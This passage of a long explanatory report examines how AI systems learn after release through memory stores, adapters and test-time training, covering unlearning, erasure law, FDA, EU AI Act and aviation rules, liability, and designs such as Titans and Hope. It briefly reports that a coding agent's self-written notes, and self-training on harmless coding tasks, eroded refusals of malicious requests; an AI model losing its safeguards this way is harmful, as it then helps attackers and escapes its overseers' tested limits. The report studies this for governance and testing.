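Lin, Xu and colleagues tested for the same problem by giving their unlearned models a memory store, a search tool over local pages, or both. For Qwen after KL minimisation, the score on forgotten authors rose from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory and to 36.9 with memory and search. Of the three unlearning methods, this one gave the lowest score for the model alone but the highest for the complete agent, so a vendor who tested only the weights would have picked the worst method for the agent that customers use.

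Lin, Xu and colleagues conclude that memory can restore what unlearning removed, but they also state that the memory store contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, it can't have supplied the missing facts. Scores for those authors may have risen because the notes helped the model phrase its answers more like the correct ones, or prompted it to use knowledge still in its weights. Scores for the other authors rose even more, from 19.1 to 63.0, which fits a general improvement.

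The search results also need careful interpretation. With search alone, Qwen's score on forgotten authors fell to 4.1 after gradient difference, but the model left 58% of the answers blank and did almost as badly on the authors it was supposed to remember.

### What regulators have said about trained models

European law gives people the right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. That right may apply to the June adapter, depending partly on whether the adapter contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

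According to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so a model isn't anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's training data, or of obtaining it through questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case and consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The vendor would therefore need test evidence before telling the customer that nothing about her remained in the adapter.

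If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The authority has to weigh the harm against the cost and feasibility, and may consider that the company could retrain the model instead. A vendor that trained chats into an adapter it can retrain in an afternoon would therefore have a cheaper remedy to offer than one that trained them into its main model.

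The EDPB also lists unlearning among several extra measures that can count in a company's favour, but it does not treat it as proof of erasure. Another is a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to object. If the vendor had waited a month after 21 June, it could have dropped the chats of anyone who objected by late July without changing any weights, but the customer's request in August would still have come too late.

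In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. Its 2021 order against the photo storage company Everalbum covered facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. Destroying the whole model avoids the difficulties of unlearning. But the FTC uses these orders to punish companies for how they obtained or used data, and they don't give individual customers a way to have one chat removed from a model.

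A South Korean case involved both memory and weights. In April 2021 the country's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the maker of the chatbot Iruda, 103.3 million won. The company had collected private KakaoTalk messages through its other apps and used them to train Iruda's model without valid consent. It had also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a bank from which the chatbot chose its replies. Deleting a message from the bank would have stopped Iruda from repeating it, but would not have changed a model already trained on it.

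### Separate settings for memory and training

AI assistants' settings also separate memory from training. In late 2025, both ChatGPT and Claude had one setting for memory and another for whether the company could train on a user's chats, so switching off one didn't switch off the other. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat also didn't delete any memory saved from it, which the user had to delete separately.

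Neither training switch changed models that were already trained. When Anthropic introduced its setting for consumers in 2025, it explained that turning the setting off would stop future training on their chats, but that existing models and training already under way might still include them. Most people probably expect a delete button to do more. A clearer design would show, beside each chat, whether it has produced a saved memory and whether any training run has used it. This would require the same lineage that the kitchen shop needs.

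### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A log that nobody can alter helps the manager find everything made from the customer's chat, but it may also preserve what the customer wants erased. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data a firm needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The shop may well have to keep the record of the refund payment for its accounts, but that wouldn't justify keeping the reason for the refund, her pregnancy, in a permanent log.

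| Way round the conflict | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Log only identifiers, and keep the chats in a store that allows deletion | The identifiers still show that she complained, when, and which lessons the assistant used |
| Encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key, and destroy the key on request | Copies of the key may survive, and so may decrypted text in summaries or training archives |
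| Keep a keyed hash of the deleted text, so that software can block its return (Saleh and colleagues) | It recognises only the exact text, and anyone with the key can test guesses |
| Keep a blocklist of deleted records (Wang and colleagues) | It is itself a record of deletions, and misses the same fact under a new identifier |

The shop could sensibly use identifiers in the log and encrypt each customer's chats with a separate key. If the manager destroyed the customer's key, the log would still show that a chat existed and which summaries, notes and training runs had used it. Staff would have to follow those links before destroying the key, since they might need to read the chat to recognise traces of it elsewhere. Afterwards, they could also delete the customer's name from the log's index.

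Deletion also creates a reason to keep other people's data. The software can replay a session without one fact only if it has a record of everything else that entered the session. Similarly, the vendor needs the other 9,599 chats to retrain the June adapter without the customer's. If the shop deletes all chats after three months to protect its customers' privacy, most of the June training set will be gone by the time she asks, and the vendor won't be able to rebuild the same adapter without her chat. It could still detach the adapter and train a new one from the base model on more recent chats, as long as the June adapter wasn't used in writing them.

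## What do laws and regulators require of systems that learn after release?

Neither the shop nor the vendor needed outside permission for the March note or the June adapter. Regulators in medicine, aviation and other high-risk fields control changes to AI after release, but they wrote most of their rules with retraining in mind. Those rules apply fairly clearly to a new set of weights, but much less clearly to a frozen model whose memory store keeps growing.

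### Medical devices: locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change usually has to apply again, so one whose software is meant to keep improving could have to apply repeatedly. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm doesn't change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different result after an update. Most of the AI software that FDA had authorised by then was locked.

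FDA also divides adaptation into learning and updating. Learning can be as simple as adding new cases to a training database, and the update happens when the manufacturer deploys a new version. The kitchen shop's vendor collected chats from March to June and updated the assistant when it attached the adapter, so it had time to run tests before the update. A memory store may leave no time for tests, because the software can retrieve a note for the next customer's request as soon as it saves the note.

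Whether a frozen model with a memory store is locked depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the customer's message, the assistant is adaptive, since the same complaint could get a different reply in April than in February. If the input also includes the retrieved notes, the model is still locked. Read strictly, the definition would exclude many assistants even without memory, because software picks their words partly at random. FDA gives a static look-up table as one example of a locked algorithm, but a memory store is a look-up table that keeps changing, so it makes more sense to call the whole system adaptive.

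### Approving changes in advance

FDA's solution was to approve some changes before they happen, and Congress gave it explicit legal authority to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and FDA kept them when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The plan is optional, according to FDA's webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025). A manufacturer without one applies again when it wants to make a significant change.

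One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so those below are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Entry for the patient monitor |
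|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will apply it, and whether it affects all devices or only some | Retrain the model on more patients to reduce false alarms, on all devices, once a year |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | Test on separate patients; false alarms must fall significantly, and the share of emergencies detected may drop by no more than 2 points from 90% |
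| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Staff ignore fewer alarms, but the monitor could miss an emergency |

Suppose the retrained monitor detects 89.5% of 2,000 emergencies in the test. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be as low as 88.2%, which is above the 88% limit. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version, update the label, inform users and document the change. If the test had included only 500 emergencies, 89.5% would not be enough, because the true figure could be as low as 86.8%.

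If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to add this to the monitor's stated uses, because the plan covers neither the prediction nor a way to test it. The new use triggers this requirement, regardless of how far the weights have moved. Departing from the planned method can also trigger a review. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but must apply again because it has to judge the software's outputs against a different standard from the one in the protocol.

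To limit gradual decline under the plan, FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, much as Lonkar does with a fixed reference version. If a change fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record it and keep the old version. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court injunction.

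FDA doesn't say how many devices have a plan, or whether any of them learns continuously. Its guidance allows for continuous learning, which it defines as software automatically applying changes to the AI model, and suggests setting boundaries on such updates. But its six examples are all hypothetical, and in each one the manufacturer makes and tests the change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) similarly describes the August version as a way for manufacturers to update software without a new application for each covered change.

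### Does a device's memory count?

FDA's definition of continuous learning covers only changes to the AI model, so it doesn't clearly include changes to a memory store. A broader rule might cover those, because manufacturers generally have to apply again for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, whichever part of the device changes.

Ventilator software might store the note "doctors on this ward prefer smaller breaths" and then recommend lower settings for every patient there. The note could count as an ordinary hospital record, like a patient's weight, or as a modification of the device. It seems to be a modification if it changes recommendations for future patients, because retraining the model on that ward's data could have the same effect.

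The existing plan could accommodate such notes without listing each one in advance, as it already does for future weights. FDA already distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which reflect a particular hospital or patient. A manufacturer could specify who can write notes, which settings the notes can influence, and what tests the device must pass as notes accumulate.

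Record-keeping is a bigger gap. The quality rules behind the 2024 guidance required manufacturers to document changes and approvals, and to keep records for the device's expected life and at least two years after its release. New rules replaced most of them in February 2026, but FDA considers the overall requirements substantially similar. The required records could contain much of what the June adapter's record contains. But FDA doesn't recommend that change plans include a log of which memories the software retrieved for each patient, so an investigator might be able to reconstruct an update but not a particular recommendation the software made.

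### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, so it could also cover a system's stored memory. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A refund assistant would probably fall outside those rules.

These rules don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Many systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Filling a memory store as intended may never count as a design change, so an old system could learn a great deal and remain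 exempt.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the system's assessed purpose can also count. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, to check that the system meets those requirements. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

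This resembles FDA's plan, except that providers of most hiring and credit systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no regulator has to approve the planned changes before release.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback loop could arise in software that ranks job applicants with a frozen model and a memory store. After recruiters pass over several people with career gaps, the software stores the note "recruiters rarely interview applicants with career gaps." It then ranks such applicants lower, recruiters interview fewer of them, and the note appears to gain support.

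The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", but its introductory text associates adaptiveness with self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Software that writes and follows its own notes changes in this way, so the better reading is that memory counts as learning. A provider could object that memory is an ordinary function and only the data in it changes, but the applicant with a career gap suffers the same harm whether the bias is in a note or in an adapter.

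Even on this reading, most individual notes wouldn't be substantial modifications, because the provider planned for the software to write notes and most of them don't affect compliance. The note about career gaps might count as a substantial modification. Stating that "the system learns from recruiters" shouldn't be enough to exempt that note, since the Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant. The provider could instead bar notes about protected or closely related characteristics, and specify tests for the system to pass as the store grows.

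Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. These logs are closer to an audit trail than FDA's change records are, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to record the identifiers of the memories behind each decision.

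Providers and the organisations that use the systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short, because if the software wrote its note in March, the log entry could be deleted by October while the note was still lowering applicants' rankings. A provider should keep the record of a note for at least as long as the note, or anything made from it, remains in use. Data-protection law limits what these records can contain, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* says developers should carefully document any automated retraining on personal data.

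Under Article 25, an employer also takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Training an adapter on the employer's own past hiring decisions could well count as a substantial modification, but leaving the provider's memory function switched on probably wouldn't.

### One-third of the original computation

Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Guidelines that the European Commission published that summer suggest an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one: the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, and include documenting it and summarizing the new training data.

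Few adapters would come close to the threshold. If the vendor's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its training corresponds to about 5 trillion. The June run covered 9,600 chats three times. At 1,000 tokens per chat, that is about 29 million tokens, less than one part in 170,000 of the threshold. The notes in the memory store required no training, so they don't count toward the threshold, however many there are.

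A company that retrains constantly might reach 5 trillion tokens through many small updates. If Cursor used 3 billion tokens for each of the checkpoints it produces every five hours, it would pass that total after around 1,670 updates, or just under a year. This matters only if regulators add successive updates together.

The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid treating every small business with an adapter as a model developer, but it is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. The frozen coding agent would count as unmodified, even though it refused far fewer malicious requests once it had its own notes.

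### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, but not online learning, in which a model trains while in use. A manufacturer can still collect flight data and train a better version, but must submit that version as a change to the approved system. The guidance also recommends recording enough operational data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, for instance to accident investigators.

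This suits aviation, where the evidence of safety applies to one exact configuration. But if a cockpit assistant kept notes on earlier flights, its advice could change even though its model stayed the same. To keep the approved configuration, the manufacturer would have to freeze the notes too, or show that they couldn't affect anything important.

| Rules | What counts as a change | What someone must or should record | Does a growing memory store count? |
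|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Anything that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Changes, approvals and test results | Unclear |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Events throughout the system's life | Probably, if it changes behaviour |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Training with more than a third of the original computation | The modification and its training data | No |
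| EASA guidance, aviation | A new version of a frozen model | Data needed to explain the system's behaviour | Not addressed directly |

### Capability added around the model

Rules based on training computation assume that training largely determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this approach model-level governance and argue that it misses improvements made without a better base model. Such improvements can come from more computation while the model answers, from tools and supporting software, or from access to restricted data.

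One of their examples is a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which matched larger reasoning models when it used a new method for spending more computation on each problem. Another is Google's Big Sleep, a language model agent with a code browser and a debugger, which was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A developer can't anticipate every combination of model, method, and tools before release, so its tests may underestimate what people will do with the model.

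Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a future problem because it typically requires weights that change in use. They don't discuss memory stores, but their scheme seems to group them with tools and supporting software. They also put fine-tuning for a narrow purpose in that group, so the March note and the June adapter could end up in the same category. That grouping makes sense for deciding whether the developer's tests are out of date, but it doesn't help the shop's manager, who has to know which of the two to remove.

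Memory supports their argument better than some of their own examples do. Hippo's notes made a frozen model better at web tasks, and the coding agent's notes weakened its refusals even though no attacker was involved. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either change.

Others object that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems ran on models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models may be the most effective approach. Goemans and colleagues reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require a frontier model. They also accept that supervising everyone who builds on a model would be difficult, because there are so many builders with such different products.

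Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved from model developers to their customers. But they want the additional rules to complement model-level ones, not replace them, and this seems right. A developer can test a base model once for thousands of small firms that couldn't test it themselves. Rules about memory also won't make products safe if the model they are built on readily helps with malicious requests.

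The additional duties should depend on how a system is used and how much has been added to it. Goemans and colleagues propose that companies whose products substantially extend a model's capabilities run their own evaluations. They also suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get from a model over a given period. For a model likely to have a memory store, the developer could let it complete 1,000 ordinary tasks and save what it learned, then repeat the safety tests with those notes available. This wouldn't predict every customer's notes, but it could have revealed the coding agent's weakened refusals before release.

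### Who is liable for what a system learns?

A partner at the law firm Trilegal argued in Mint in 2026 that continual training will make pre-release tests and computation thresholds unreliable. He cited MIT research in which a model with a billion weights wrote its own training notes and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them. Success on one set of puzzles is weak evidence of general capability, but the model's size didn't predict the result.

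He worries more about what models will learn at work. A model that trains on a law firm's documents could become very good at finding loopholes for criminals, and one that trains in a hospital could learn which treatments kill undetected. He proposes that developers build safeguards that survive further training. Once they have, their liability should end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does, and whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable, meaning liable for harm regardless of the precautions they took.

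Strict liability would give deployers a strong reason to be careful about what their systems learn. It fits the March note, because the shop's own software wrote the note and the shop could have read it. It fits the June adapter badly, because the shop would have to pay for choices it didn't make and couldn't inspect. The vendor used data from the shop, but the vendor chose the chats, wrote the rule that favoured high ratings and ran the training.

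The condition about safeguards is also hard to meet. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, even self-training on harmless coding problems nearly eliminated one model's refusals. If developers have to show that their safeguards survive this kind of training, few could currently claim the protection the column offers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bases liability more on the manufacturer's control than on a fixed boundary. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage or data loss without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release when they judge whether it was defective. A manufacturer can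 also remain liable for a defect that arises later from software or updates under its control.

The phrase "acquire new features" could cover memory as well as weights, so a manufacturer probably couldn't avoid the question by keeping its model frozen. The directive wouldn't help the kitchen shop recover its money, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as needless refunds. The shop's claim against the vendor would depend mainly on their contract, which should specify who can train on the chats, who approves the result and who pays if it goes wrong.

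If a ventilator's learned settings injured a patient, a court would have to determine whether the hospital's notes or the manufacturer's update caused the harm. It could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as training and memory records. If the manufacturer failed to do so, the court could presume that the product was defective.

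## Does the distinction hold when memory is itself made of parameters?

The ventilator case is fairly easy because the hospital's notes are text and the manufacturer's update is a new set of weights. But some newer designs store experience as numbers inside the model, and those numbers may change during every conversation or belong to a single user.

For any of these designs, the kitchen shop's manager would want to know whether she can find one item, read it, remove it without side effects, confine it to one user, and restore an earlier state from a snapshot. A text note in one customer's file allows all five, as long as no software has summarised it, but a weight update that all customers share allows only the last.

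### An adapter for each user

If the vendor had trained a separate adapter for each customer instead of one for everybody, the chat of 9 May would have shaped only the adapter of the customer who mentioned her pregnancy. When she asked the shop in August to delete everything, the vendor could have deleted her adapter without changing the assistant for anyone else. At 50 megabytes each, adapters for 20,000 customers would take one terabyte of storage, which is affordable.

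The manager still couldn't read the adapter or remove a single fact from it. If the customer wanted the assistant to forget her pregnancy but remember that she likes light pans, the vendor would have to retrain her adapter on edited records. The adapter's effects stay confined to her only if the software attaches the right file to each request and nobody trains a shared model on chats written with it.

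A few chats are also poor training material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that learning a preference from a single message is especially likely to damage a model's general abilities. When they used an ordinary adapter to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 71%. They didn't test personal adapters, but the result suggests that an assistant could learn a customer's taste in pans and become worse at answering her other questions.

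Gabe Goodhart of IBM told IBM Think that continual learning could produce personalised models, but that a model behaving differently for different users raises security and consistency problems. With 20,000 adapters, the vendor would have 20,000 versions of the assistant to test.

### Titans, a memory that trains as it reads

In test-time training, part of a model keeps learning while it processes text. Google's Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) contains a small neural network, M, that serves as its memory. M's weights change during use, while the rest of the model stays frozen.

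For each token x, the model calculates a key k and a value v, roughly a label and the content to file under it. M tries to predict the value from the key. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The model then updates the memory in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ is large for unexpected tokens, so they change the weights more. S, the change to apply at this token, combines the correction for the current error, scaled by θ, with a share η of the previous change. The previous change is included because the text just after a surprising token is often worth remembering too. The forgetting gate, α, sets the fraction of the old memory that fades, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If α were 1% at every token, half of a stored change would be gone after 69 tokens. The model calculates η, θ and α afresh from each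 token. To look something up, it runs a query through M without changing the weights.

Behrouz and colleagues tested retention by hiding a piece of information in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy on the version of the test where the older designs did worst. TTT, an earlier form of test-time training, lacks the carried-over surprise and the forgetting gate.

| Design | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
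|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 78.8% | 28.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Titans, memory alone | 90.4% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Titans, memory with attention | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

Language models usually look back at earlier text through attention, but Behrouz and colleagues tested a version that used only the memory. Deliberate forgetting helped this memory retain what mattered. When they removed the gate that controls forgetting, accuracy on a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

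Outside evidence is weaker. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt a small version of Titans and had to guess at several details because Google had published no code. The memory improved their model's results, but when they froze everything else and updated only the memory on new text, performance barely moved over 50 passes and then slowly declined. They suspect that the changing memory became incompatible with the frozen part. Their version was too small to settle how well Titans works, but it gives good reason to expect that a saved memory is useful only with the exact model that produced it.

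### Why one item can't be subtracted from Titans

Each correction in Titans depends on what the memory already contains. A much simpler example is a memory that holds a single number, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value. Fact A has the value 4, so the memory moves from 0 to 2. Fact B has the value 8, so it moves from 2 to 5. If an engineer subtracts the 2 that A contributed, the memory holds 3, but a memory updated only with B would hold 4, because B adds less when A comes first.

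The engineer can still remove A exactly by restoring a snapshot taken before it and replaying the later text. Yao and colleagues used the same remedy for an agent's working state.

In ordinary use, this may not be necessary. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) note in *Nested Learning* that knowledge from test-time training disappears when the context does. Although Titans stores experience in weights, that experience lasts about as long as the conversation context unless the operator saves the state of M between conversations.

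### Hope and memories that return

*Nested Learning* also presents Hope, which combines a chain of blocks that update at different speeds with a version of Titans that can modify its own learning process. One block might change every 16 tokens and another every 1,000. Each block adds up the corrections since its last update and applies them together. In an ordinary language model, the corresponding blocks never change during use.

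Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama models to this arrangement with 15 billion tokens of further training. The models then had to learn new categories of short text, such as 77 kinds of banking query, without losing the old ones. Hope was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods tested on all three text collections. Goodhart judged that Google's results don't solve the problem of forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

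Behrouz and colleagues argue that when a fast block loses something, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back. This helps retention but is a serious drawback for deletion. Wang and colleagues had to clean two separate places to stop deleted material from flowing back, whereas Hope has a built-in route for its return.

A design's name does not show where the design stores information. Behrouz and colleagues call Hope's chain of blocks a "continuum memory system". *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) uses the same term for two caches of past prompts and responses, which an operator could read and delete like any other text.

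### Memory layers with a million slots

The adapter in the experiment by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues did so much damage partly because an adapter affects how the model processes every token. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) traces this explanation to Robert French, who observed in 1991 that networks forget because their representations overlap, and that networks with sparser representations forget less.

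Lin and colleagues therefore replaced one of the model's layers with a pool of a million slots, each containing 1,024 trained numbers. For every token, the model runs four searches and blends the contents of the 32 best-matching slots from each. A new fact should change only the slots that are specific to it, so the software gives each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

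B is the number of batches of general text the software checked beforehand, here 1,000, and b is how many of them used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 used, perhaps because it helps with grammar, scores log(1,001/1,001) = 0 and stays unchanged. For a slot that only nine used, the second factor is log(1,001/10), or about 4.6. In the trivia experiment, training changed the 500 highest-scoring slots for each batch and froze everything else.

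The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Its score on the general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with the adapter and 89% when training changed all the weights.

These layers also make it possible to partly locate where a fact is stored. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model used both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found between 100 and 500. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is named Vienna, they found 169 shared slots, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

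They didn't try to delete a fact. An engineer could save the old contents of the 500 slots and restore them later, but other facts may have changed some of the same slots by then. If 1,000 facts each changed 500 slots at random, later facts would have altered about 39% of the slots that the first one used. Restoring those slots would damage the later facts. Related facts probably share more slots than this random estimate assumes.

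The low rate of forgetting also depends on choosing the right slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights and compared two rules for scoring slots. The original rule preserved general knowledge better on one set of facts, and the paper's new rule did better on the other. Adding the layers disrupted the model at first, so it needed repair training before it could learn anything new.

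Other designs combine these approaches. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) describes a memory that, like the one in Titans, changes as the model reads its input. But this memory is divided into slots, and the model reads or writes only some of them at each step.

### A memory from which one fact can be subtracted

In August 2026 Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, reported a memory that does allow one fact to be removed. It is a single list of 2,048 numbers, attached to a very small language model that reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Every byte has a fixed random code. To store a byte, the software combines its code with a key made from the preceding seven bytes, a step called binding, and adds the result to the list:

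memory = β₁(k₁ ⊛ v₁) + β₂(k₂ ⊛ v₂) + …

Here k is the key, v is the code for the byte, ⊛ is the binding operation, and β is the write strength the model set for that pair. Unlike in Titans, neither the keys nor the codes depend on what the memory already contains. The software can therefore recalculate a fact's pairs from its original text and subtract them. In the example with the values 4 and 8, this memory would hold 12, and subtracting 4 would leave exactly 8.

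Fountzoulas hid five facts in filler text, each a six-character label with a six-character value. Before the subtraction, the model got 82.5% of the characters right. Afterwards, it got 4.3% right for the erased fact, where chance was 3.8%, and 84.1% for the other four. On texts four times as long as those used in training, accuracy on the erased fact fell from 81.0% to 3.1%, and accuracy on the others was 84.5%. The memory by itself also scored at about chance on the erased fact, which suggests that the fact was gone rather than hidden by the rest of the model.

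Subtraction can also identify which fact an answer came from. Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn and checked which removal most weakened a given character of the answer. For characters the model got right, this identified the correct fact every time.

The test was tiny, with a model of about 0.2 million weights and a memory that had five facts to keep apart. A database would also have returned all five without error. The memory made little difference when Fountzoulas attached it to a model that handles whole words. Fountzoulas, the sole author, has filed a provisional patent application on the mechanism and presents the method as a basis for meeting legal duties to erase data. The arithmetic is sound, but that claim is premature on this evidence.

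Subtraction also requires the original text, so the shop couldn't calculate what to subtract if it had already deleted the customer's chat. If the assistant had repeated her news in a later reply, the memory would also contain a second copy under a different key.

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) uses a coarser version in a system that sorts inputs into classes. The system's memory starts at zero for each stream of inputs and has one row per class, so the software can set a deleted class's row to zero. It can't remove a single example this way, because each row combines many examples.

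### How the designs compare

None of these papers tests all five conditions. Most of the answers below follow from how each design works, assuming the operator saves snapshots.

| Where the experience is | Locate one item? | Read it? | Remove it without side effects? | Confine it to one user? | Restore a snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in one customer's file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
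| Adapter per user | Only the whole adapter | No | Only by retraining that adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Test-time training, including Titans | No | No | Only by replaying later text | Yes, if each user has a separate state | Yes, with the same base model |
| Hope | No | No | Only by replay, from before any block learned it | Only if each user has a copy of every changing block | Yes, if all blocks go back together |
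| Sparse memory layers | Roughly, to a few hundred slots | No | Untested, and facts share slots | No, in a shared model | Yes |
| Sum of bound pairs | Yes, with the original text | Partly, with the right key | Yes, in one very small test | Yes, if each user has a separate list | Yes |
| Unsourced summary shared by all users | The summary, but not whose chats it came from | Yes | Not one customer's contribution | No | Yes |

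### Two ways to draw the line

One way to separate memory from weight updates is by location. Any change to numbers inside the model is a weight update, and anything stored outside it is memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* comes close to this view when it classifies state by where it physically persists. The rule is easy to enforce because an auditor can hash the model's files to check whether they have changed. It also protects the consistency that customers value. Goodhart writes that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust", because a system that worked yesterday should work today.

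The strongest objection is that where an update is stored is a poor guide to its consequences. Under this rule, an adapter that only one customer uses would need the same approval as retraining the model for everybody. One long conversation with Titans would count as thousands of weight updates, all of which disappear when the conversation ends. But an unsourced summary that shapes replies to every customer would count only as memory.

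Behrouz and colleagues go further in *Nested Learning* and reject the boundary. They define memory as any change in a network caused by an input, so initial training and a single conversation differ only in scale and speed. This may well be a good description of how networks learn. The practical difference remains, though, because an operator can end a conversation in a second but can't undo a model's initial training.

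Alternatively, we can draw the line by the five properties. A per-user adapter is then closer to memory, because the vendor can find it, detach it, limit it to one person and restore an old copy. The unsourced summary is closer to a weight update, because it affects everyone and nobody can remove one customer's contribution. These differences matter when the manager has to reverse a change or answer a deletion request.

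But an adapter that is easy to remove can still do harm while it is attached. Self-training weakened refusals in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, and an adapter could do the same for one customer without anybody noticing. If calling the adapter memory let the vendor skip safety tests, the classification would make the system less safe.

The five properties are a better basis than location for decisions about deletion and rollback, but location is better for deciding what to test. A shared summary also differs from a weight update because the manager can read it and strike out a false line within minutes. No design in the table that stores experience in weights allows this.

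### Records for a mixed system

Suppose the vendor's next assistant combines text notes, an adapter for each customer and a Titans-style memory that it saves between conversations. A log of retrieved notes would no longer be enough, because the model uses its whole Titans memory at every token and there is no separate retrieval to record. The log entry for each reply should identify the retrieved notes, the base model, the adapter and the saved state of the memory at the start of the conversation.

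Each saved state needs a record of the state before it, the chats that changed it, and their order. Order matters because a memory that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each new value ends at 5 if it receives 4 and then 8, but at 4 if it receives 8 and then 4. The snapshot must include both the memory's parameters, M, and the change carried over from the last token, S, because the next update will come out differently without S.

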